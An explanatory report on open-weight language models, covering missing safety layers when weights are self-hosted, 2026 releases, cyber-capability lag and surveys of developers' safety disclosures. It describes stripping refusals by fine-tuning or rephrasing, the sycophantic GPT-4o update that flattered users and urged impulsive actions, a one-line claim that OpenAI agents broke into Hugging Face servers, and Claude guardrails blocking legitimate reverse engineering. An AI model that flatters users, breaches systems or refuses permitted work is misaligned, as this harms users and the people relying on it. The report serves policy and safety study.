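# Open-Weight Language Models from Companies and Startups, and Why Their Safety Support Lags Behind Release

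## What does it mean to release a model's weights, and what does safety support consist of?

An open-weight language model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. Meta, Google, OpenAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all publish such models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through a service that its developer controls or licenses. Both kinds can help with harmful tasks. A model's safety support consists of the testing, documentation, safeguards, release controls and later maintenance that its developer provides to guard against this. Open-weight models mostly come with less safety support than closed models of similar ability, and the amount varies a good deal. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels,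 found wide disparities between developers and no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

### What a developer publishes

Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training and uses to produce text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips to train. Its weights are stored in 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 gigabytes), small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop's disk.

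The file is as small as it is because of quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, a common format, the weights of gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored more than 90% of them at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes. Quantisation therefore lets more people run a model without going through any company. It can also make a model less safe. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact.

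Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. As Özcan and colleagues explain, an advanced model consists of training data, code and weights, and open source traditionally means that all of it is public. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further but cannot rebuild it from scratch. They also cannot check what went into it, which matters to a company deciding whether to trust a model from a developer it does not know. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes the same distinction, but many releases that their developers call open source include neither the data nor the full code.

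The weights matter most for misuse because they are all someone needs to repurpose a model. Licences do little to change that. gpt-oss comes with a usage policy and an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Other developers forbid particular uses outright, but Özcan and colleagues point out that enforcement is limited: Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

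The developer of a closed model keeps the weights file under its own control. Users send text to a server, through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program call another), and get text back. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks can also serve published weights to their own customers in the same way, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes. The host, rather than the model's developer, then decides which protections to put around the model.

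### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone wants a program that encrypts a hospital's files and displays a ransom demand. On a well-protected closed service, the request meets several obstacles:

1. The user needs an account, and the developer may check who is behind it.
2. An input filter, usually a separate classifier, scans the request and can block it before the model produces anything.
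3. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it, because its developer trained it to.
4. If the model complies, an output filter scans the answer and can hold it back.
5. The developer monitors usage, so a pattern across many requests can come to light even when each of them looks harmless.
6. The developer can ban the account.

Closed services vary in how many of these layers they have and how well each works, but some do ban accounts for misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found uses of Claude that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

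If the same person downloads an open-weight model and types the same request at home, there is no account to check, no filter runs, and the developer gets no log. Only the third obstacle, the refusal, remains.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which the developer first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it answer many prompts, rates the answers against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. If refusing to write ransomware is rated above writing it, the model learns to refuse. This behavior is part of the weights, so everyone who downloads them gets it. It need not be weaker than in a closed model. On OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests, both open-weight gpt-oss models generally scored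 within one or two points of OpenAI's closed o4-mini.

However, the user at home can try to get past that one layer without anyone noticing. They can rephrase a request as often as they like. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected data to change its behaviour. Most people do this for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to legal documents or a company's own products, but the same technique works against refusals. To find out what an attacker might achieve, OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b extra training that rewarded it for answering unsafe prompts. Some safeguards withstand more fine-tuning than others.

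| Layer | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Who can add the layer to the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Developer can run it | Absent | A company that offers the model to customers |
| Input filter | Developer can run it | Absent | Whoever runs the model |
| Trained-in refusal | Present | Present until someone removes it | Model's developer before release; others by fine-tuning |
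| Output filter | Developer can run it | Absent | Whoever runs the model |
| Usage monitoring | Developer can run it | Absent | A company that offers the model, for its own traffic |
| Account ban | Developer can impose it | Absent | A company that offers the model, for its own customers |

A downstream developer, meaning a person or company that builds a product on a model someone else trained, can restore all the missing safety layers. Its customers then face much the same obstacles as users of a closed service, but a hostile user who runs the model directly will leave those layers out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters as very valuable to release alongside a model, but adds that anyone with access to the model can trivially switch them off. Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that a system's risk depends on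 how it is used and on the safeguards around the model, as well as on whether its weights are open.

Using a model without going through its developer can have advantages. OpenAI states on its help page for gpt-oss that it does not receive the data people send to self-hosted copies, and this privacy may be the main attraction for a hospital or law firm. A developer's filters can also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude models, but their guardrails misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead.

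### The six parts of safety support

A closed service's filters and bans are only the most visible part of the safety support a developer can provide. For an open-weight model, that support has six parts.

1. Testing before release establishes what harm a model could do in the form in which people will actually run it. For open weights this means testing without filters, and preferably also after hostile fine-tuning. DeepSeek adopted the first of these conditions in a policy of December 2026: according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assesses downloadable weights and its hosted service separately, and tests candidates for open release without service-level safeguards. The reason appears in the Chinese business press, where Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that the guardrails on DeepSeek's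 servers do not come with the weights.

2. Documentation tells others what the tests found. Its usual form is the model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and risks. For closed products OpenAI publishes "system cards"; it chose the humbler name for gpt-oss because other people would build and maintain the systems around the model and make their own decisions about safety.

3. Model-level safeguards are protections trained into the weights. Refusal is the best known. Another is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with text on hazardous biology.

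4. Companion tools are the software a developer offers for use around the model, above all guard models, which are classifiers that check requests or answers against a safety policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of them. A company writes its own policy, and the guard model classifies each text against it. Running such a tool is optional.

5. Control over the release covers whether a developer publishes the weights at all, when, and under what terms. In a staged release, access widens step by step, with testing in between. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) names some of the possible steps: access through a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and early access for vetted defenders. Licences and acceptable use policies, the lists of uses that a developer forbids, also belong here.

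6. Maintenance is everything that follows publication, such as corrected versions, warnings about newly found weaknesses and answers to people who report problems. For gpt-oss it is modest. OpenAI takes reports of content that violates its policies and of bugs in its reference code, but gives no help with self-hosted set-ups and refers general questions to the community on Hugging Face.

In a closed service, one company controls all six and can use one to make up for weaknesses in another. If a new trick gets past the model's refusals, the company can update a filter within hours to block it while it retrains the model, which takes longer. The developer of an open-weight model has most of its influence before publication. Afterwards it can still improve the documentation or release a new version, but other people decide whether to use either. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies not to wait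 for retrained weights, which may arrive well after a new threat does, and to have filters, access limits and human oversight that they can update themselves.

### Change, monitoring and recall

This loss of influence has three causes. Anyone can change published weights, nobody can monitor their use centrally, and nobody can recall them.

Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often failed to show the damage. Open-weight models also often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution before reaching a user, sometimes across borders, and Casper and colleagues observe that any participant along the way can introduce harmful behaviour. A company that downloads a popular model from an unfamiliar account may be getting a version the original developer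 never tested.

Without monitoring, developers know little about how their models are used. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month, but that figure doesn't show how many people run the model, what they ask of it, or how often they have removed its refusals. Anthropic could act on the misuse of Claude because the requests passed through its own systems, whereas a developer whose model runs on other people's machines has to learn about misuse from someone else.

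OpenAI showed the value of being able to recall a model in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could tell from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

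Before the launch, OpenAI had run its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The checks before release missed the fault, but OpenAI limited the damage because it could watch the model in use and then replace it.

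OpenAI gave up both abilities when it released gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues draw this contrast in what a developer can do about a fault, but they do not claim that gpt-oss has one as serious as GPT-4o's. If one came to light, OpenAI could not fix it by changing the system prompt, because the people who run the model write their own. It could publish corrected weights and ask Hugging Face to take down the old ones, which would make the faulty version harder to find. But it would have no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

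## Which companies and startups release open-weight model families?

Sixteen companies publish the best-known families of open-weight language models. A family is a line of models that one developer releases under one name in several sizes and versions. The seven Chinese companies are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax. The seven American companies are Google, OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA, IBM, Microsoft and Thinking Machines Lab. The other two are France's Mistral and South Korea's LG. Some are startups that do little except train models, while others, such as the chipmaker NVIDIA and the phone maker Xiaomi, earn most of their money from other businesses.

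### The newest releases

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the largest models that anyone can download. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Like most large open-weight models, it is a mixture of experts, which means it is divided into many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word fragment. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation an answer takes, but all 2.8 trillion normally have to fit in memory. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits. Even the four-bit version needs at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while gpt-oss-120b needs only one.

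Other new releases are easier to run. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Muse Spark Open fits on two Apple Mac Studio computers. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) says Alibaba designed that model for local use. As its name indicates, it has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Someone working alone at home who wants ransomware could run this model. To use Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would have to rent a cluster or go through a hosting company, which could add filters.

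In autumn 2026 several developers announced models first and published the weights later, or promised to. Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October and said the weights would follow by the end of the month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that they have been on Hugging Face since 29 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after announcing the model. Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November, and Exame's *Tencent lança Hy4 e diz colocar nova IA entre os modelos* (2026) reports that the weights and technical safety documents were to follow within days. Tencent released a smaller version, Hy4 flash, on 17 November as a service only, but plans to open it too (Tencent, 2026).

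MiniMax unveiled M4 on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). Its last open-weight flagship was M3 (The Decoder, *MiniMax M3*). Thinking Machines Lab published two models in July and introduced a third, Inkling 2 Small, on 5 November without releasing its weights. The company said it intended to release them the following week, once outside testers had finished (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

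The table adds licences from Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* and Mynavi News' *元OpenAI CTO率いるThinking Machines、初のモデル公開 性能競争よりカスタマイズ重視* (2026), and GLM-5.3's date from the journalists Ding and Anderson. Sizes are total parameters, with active parameters in brackets.

| Family | Developer | Latest open release | Size and licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
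| Qwen | Alibaba, Chinese e-commerce and cloud group | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 4 December 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion) | TechNode |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, Chinese startup | V4-Pro, spring 2026, then V4.1-Flash | MIT-style licence, no limit on hosting | Financial Express |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI, Chinese startup | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion); own licence, large hosts need an agreement | Metro Libre |
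| GLM | Z.ai, Chinese AI company | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | – | Ding and Anderson |
| Hy | Tencent, Chinese internet group | Hy4, announced 4 November 2026, weights promised within days | 770 billion (49 billion) in the August preview | Exame |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, listed Chinese startup | M3, 2026; weights of M4 planned | M4: 2.74 trillion (66 billion) | Mediasat |
| Llama and Muse | Meta, US social media group | Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion); large hosts need a commercial licence | CNA, Financial Express |
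| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US AI company | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | 117 billion for the larger; Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's model card |
| Nemotron | NVIDIA, US chipmaker | Nemotron 3 Ultra, by July 2026 | – | Mynavi News |
| Mistral | Mistral AI, French startup | Mistral Large 4, 29 October 2026 | About 1 trillion (52 billion); modified MIT licence, hosts need a commercial licence | news.at |
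| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab, US startup | Inkling and Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Inkling: 975 billion (41 billion), Apache 2.0; Inkling-Small: 276 billion (12 billion) | Mynavi News |

Google's Gemma, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi are mostly smaller models, which a company can run on its own modest hardware. Xiaomi publishes the MiMo family, and LG publishes EXAONE.

### Why companies give their weights away

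Large models are expensive to train, and developers earn nothing directly from downloads. The companies therefore need another way to recover the money, and most have more than one.

NVIDIA has the simplest motive for releasing open models. It sells the processors most people use to train and run models, so it stands to gain from any free model that increases demand for them. Alibaba is in a similar position because it rents out computing power and its chipmaking unit, T-Head, designs AI processors. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba is building everything from models to chips and wants 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Alibaba can even profit from a rival's model. MiniMax adapted M4 to both T-Head's and Huawei's processors, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic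 computing advances*. Tencent sells access to its own and other companies' models through one cloud service, TokenHub. Google, Microsoft and IBM also sell cloud computing, and a developer who starts with one of their small models may later pay for a larger system.

Meta releases open weights mainly to win developers who might otherwise build on a closed rival, and Financial Express calls the weights a "developer magnet". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI. Open release also suits Meta's business, since it has no cloud business on the scale of Google's or Microsoft's and loses little if other people run its models. In spring 2025, OpenAI announced that it would publish its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* linked the decision to the growing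 popularity of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Open-weight developers also compete with one another. In summer 2026, Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3 but still offered the model only through its app and API when Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8. Alibaba said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and that its weights would be released "soon". The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba partly wanted to break Kimi's momentum.

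Moonshot can make money from a model it intends to give away because it opens its own service before publishing the weights. The promise of weights attracts attention, and until they are released, anyone who wants to try the model has to use that service. By June 2026 Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue and was planning to go public in as little as six months. MiniMax and Mistral also opened their APIs before publishing weights. MiniMax also has shareholders, and its stock rose by as much as 48% the day after it unveiled M4, when early testers had reported good results.

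This business model is vulnerable because, once the weights are public, a cloud company can serve the same model more cheaply and take the customers. Several developers guard against this in their licences. A company that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Meta sets the same $20 million threshold for companies that want to sell access to Muse Spark Open. Mistral goes further and requires anyone who offers Mistral Large 4 as a service to get a commercial licence. DeepSeek also sells API access but lets other companies host its models without any such limit, so the need for revenue does not fully explain a developer's terms.

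Thinking Machines Lab lets customers download the weights of its model, Inkling, for free, and makes its money when they pay to fine-tune it on the company's platform, Tinker. It calls Inkling a good base for customisation and acknowledges that stronger models exist. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* points out that an organisation that adapts the model could become responsible for the safety of its own version. Thinking Machines Lab also defends openness on principle. It argues that people who do a particular job know best what an AI system should do in it, and that open weights let them inspect and revise the choices of those who trained the model.

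Government policy is another motive in China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, finds that state support contributed substantially to their development, but was not the only cause and may not continue. According to the brief, it is also doubtful that the companies' various ways of profiting from adoption will last. If they do not, a company may stop publishing its best weights for reasons unrelated to safety.

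### Who has drawn back

Meta moved away from open weights and then partly returned to them. It built its reputation among developers on Llama, whose fourth generation came out with open weights in April 2025. A year later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. In August 2026 it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and in October it released Muse Spark Open, which it describes as the most capable American open-weight model to date. Anyone who had built products on Llama therefore waited about 18 months for a comparable release, which came with stricter terms for large hosting companies.

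Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters and reports that Alibaba promised smaller open models from the same series. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared 18 days later and is about one-seventieth of the size. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed was a change from the summer, when Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8 and said it would open a model of 2.4 trillion parameters. But Alibaba had kept large models closed before. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reports that Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, an earlier flagship with more than a trillion parameters, only through its own services.

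Security concerns may explain the decision. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson list Qwen4-Max among several Chinese models released after the proposal with weaker offensive cyber abilities. But Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, and it still sells foreign customers access through data centres in Singapore and Virginia. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

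Other developers still publish large models but limit some of their abilities. Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber functions before release, and Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. MiniMax weakened the cyber abilities of M4's public version and reserves a stronger version for approved security researchers. In contrast, Baidu, a Chinese search company that had long kept its models closed, had begun to release the weights of some flagship models by the end of 2025.

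### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

The difference in safety support matters more as open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones. If open-weight models were many years behind, limited testing would do little harm, because closed models would have had the same dangerous abilities for years and defenders would have had time to prepare. Two organisations have measured the lag in months.

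Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The lag is the time between when a closed model reaches a given score and when an open-weight model that matches it is released. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged about three months. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is about four months. The average covers coding, mathematics and general knowledge together, so it can hide a much larger gap in one field.

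In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the cyber abilities of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. AISI found a lag of four to seven months. Internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown six to ten months.

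AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 tasks, such as finding a vulnerability in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

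In the second kind of test, a model must carry out a complete attack on a company network simulated by AISI, without human help. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and this gap is the upper end of AISI's headline range of four to seven months. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber work at its release. AISI's range therefore understates V4-Pro's lag, at least on long attacks.

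AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has far fewer of them than individual tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The results do not cover biology or any other field.

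A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model four months behind may be much less capable. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon an open-weight model will make similar ones.

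Among later releases, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer to its competitors on some tasks than on others. In Moonshot's own results, republished by IT之家, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a related test of scientific work, it scored 38.1% against 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, it scored 74.7 against Astra's 100, partly because Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's cybersecurity training.

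Open-weight models look weaker in evidence from actual users than in their best benchmark results. Agent Arena, a ranking of AI agents, estimates a model's performance from signals in real sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. In early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. MiniMax concedes that M4 is well behind the best models from outside China. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects American models to extend their lead in 2027.

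Even a lag at the top of these ranges leaves defenders little time. AISI treats the lag as a chance to prepare by using the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A hospital that needs a year to replace an insecure system, for example, would not finish within seven months.

### How widely people use them

Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times. In March 2025, Zuckerberg said Llama had been downloaded one billion times since its launch in 2023. That figure covers every size and version over two years, so it can't be compared with the monthly count for gpt-oss-120b alone. Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model, because an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, while a cloud company can download a model once and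 serve it to thousands of customers.

Hosted use is easier to count, but only for the company that runs the service. Tencent reported in October 2026 that WorkBuddy, its AI assistant for office work, had handled more than 9 billion task requests since March, from customers in more than 50 industries. WorkBuddy offers the Hy models, but the total does not show how many requests went to them. For safety purposes, people who use Hy through WorkBuddy are similar to users of a closed model.

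Low prices help explain the demand. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A business that handles millions of routine requests may accept a somewhat weaker model to save that much. The lower prices also let attackers afford many more attempts.

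Companies also use open-weight models to build other models, a form of adoption that download counts miss. According to Stanford HAI, many Chinese developers began by building on Meta's Llama and its architecture. By the end of 2025, Stanford HAI judged that Chinese models had caught up with foreign ones in ability and adoption, or even overtaken them. Chinese models now influence American ones too. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3. The company also used open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to write some of the examples for the early stages of Inkling's post-training. It says it will produce all such data for its next model itself.

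## How much safety work do developers report when they release weights?

A company that builds on an open-weight model can run its own tests, but it relies on the developer to learn about safety work before release, and most developers publish little about it. Nearly every popular model comes with a model card, but technical reports rarely cover what a model can do after someone has altered it. Only about a fifth of the most popular models come with an acceptable use policy that users are likely to see.

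Developers may do more safety work than they publish. They may want to protect trade secrets, and a detailed account of the information a model can give about pathogens could help an attacker. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, in a public document on its models and training, says it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and develops internal systems for managing risk. But a hospital choosing between two DeepSeek models cannot tell from this general statement which versions the company tested, what it tested them for or how they performed. Unpublished work can still make a model safer, but nobody outside the company can check it or build on it.

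### What technical reports cover

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten language model families. They ranked organisations by total downloads from Hugging Face up to 15 October 2025, kept the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year, and took the most downloaded model from each. They then looked for five kinds of safety work that matter especially for open weights:

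- Data curation keeps dangerous or abusive material out of the training data.
- Tamper-resistant training makes it harder to remove a safeguard by fine-tuning.
- Tampering tests measure what a model can do after someone has deliberately altered it.
- Staged release gives the developer a chance to watch for problems before publishing the weights.
- Provenance methods, such as a watermark in the weights, help people identify a model and trace how others have changed it.

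The survey left out filters and guard models, which users can switch off. Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer had written about each of the five categories. The table shows the two categories in which they found anything. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance methods.

| Family | Developer | Safety-related data curation | Tampering tests |
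|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
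| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| Llada-8B | GSAI-ML, a Chinese university group | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten families mention data curation, but this count is somewhat generous because it includes some that describe safety training late in the process. Removing hazardous text from the much larger body of data used early in training may protect a model better against tampering, because the model acquires most of its knowledge then.

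Developers also often omit how much data they filtered out and how much computing power the filtering took. Several teams have used filtering to greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats, but it proved ineffective in gpt-oss. Without these figures, it is hard for other researchers to tell which difference in method explains the different results.

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tampering tests before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls this kind of testing uncommon, but it cites Casper and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

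Developers have no standard procedure for tampering tests. The result of a fine-tuning attack depends on the training data, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how strongly each step changes the weights. Trying every combination would be impractical, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Someone could also tamper with a model by merging it with another or by pruning it, which means deleting some of its weights. Two developers could therefore both report testing for tampering even if one used a far weaker attack. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

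According to Casper and colleagues, a safeguard may be missing from these documents because the developer did not use it, used it without reporting it, or had no effective method available. The last explanation is plausible for provenance methods, since current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as quantisation or fine-tuning. It is less convincing for tampering tests, which OpenAI ran before release, and for staged release, since Moonshot and Mistral did a simple form of it by opening an API before publishing the weights. This only improves safety if the company uses the interval to look for problems.

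Casper and colleagues measured the length of each description, not its quality, and they ask readers not to treat the table as a scorecard. They also chose each developer's most downloaded model, which favoured small models because they are easier to run. Small models are often less dangerous, so a short safety section may be reasonable for Llada-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It is harder to justify for DeepSeek-R1, which was among the strongest open-weight models of early 2025 and whose report mentions none of the five safeguards. The survey does not include Meta, Mistral or Moonshot.

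Some developers also provide more safety support than their rows suggest. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released the guard models Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard, respectively, to accompany their language models. A company that builds on Qwen3 may get more practical help from Qwen3Guard than from a longer account of how Alibaba chose its training data.

### How many families meet a standard for testing

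A larger and more recent survey comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review how developers evaluated 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers still rely on evaluation practices designed largely for closed models, which overlook the risks particular to open weights. They propose four approaches to fill this gap and check each family against them.

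Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none. This makes it less likely that Casper and colleagues happened to pick ten unusually poor reporters. The two surveys are not fully independent, however, because Stephen Casper co-wrote both.

Paskov and colleagues also wrote the standard they applied. They published it in May 2026, after all the models in their review had come out, so the result does not mean developers broke an agreed rule. A developer could have tested its model carefully in another way and still failed on all four counts.

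Outside researchers can make up for some of the missing tests, because anyone can download the weights and examine them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count this among the main benefits of open release. They point out that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, and can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. The framework is a joint project of the developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation.

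This scrutiny usually comes after the weights are released, too late to affect that decision. It also cannot reveal facts that only the developer knows, such as what it removed from the training data. A small company choosing a model this month may not have the staff to run its own tests or the time to wait for someone else's.

### What model cards contain

Many users never read a model's technical report and see only its model card. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019, and Hugging Face later adopted them for its site. Standard templates include a section on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave it blank.

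*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card of some kind, and 425 (85.0%) stated a licence. Cards for 376 models (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety, though the information was often buried in a general description. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

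Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords linked to the risks listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found at least one keyword about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and about harmful bias in 183.

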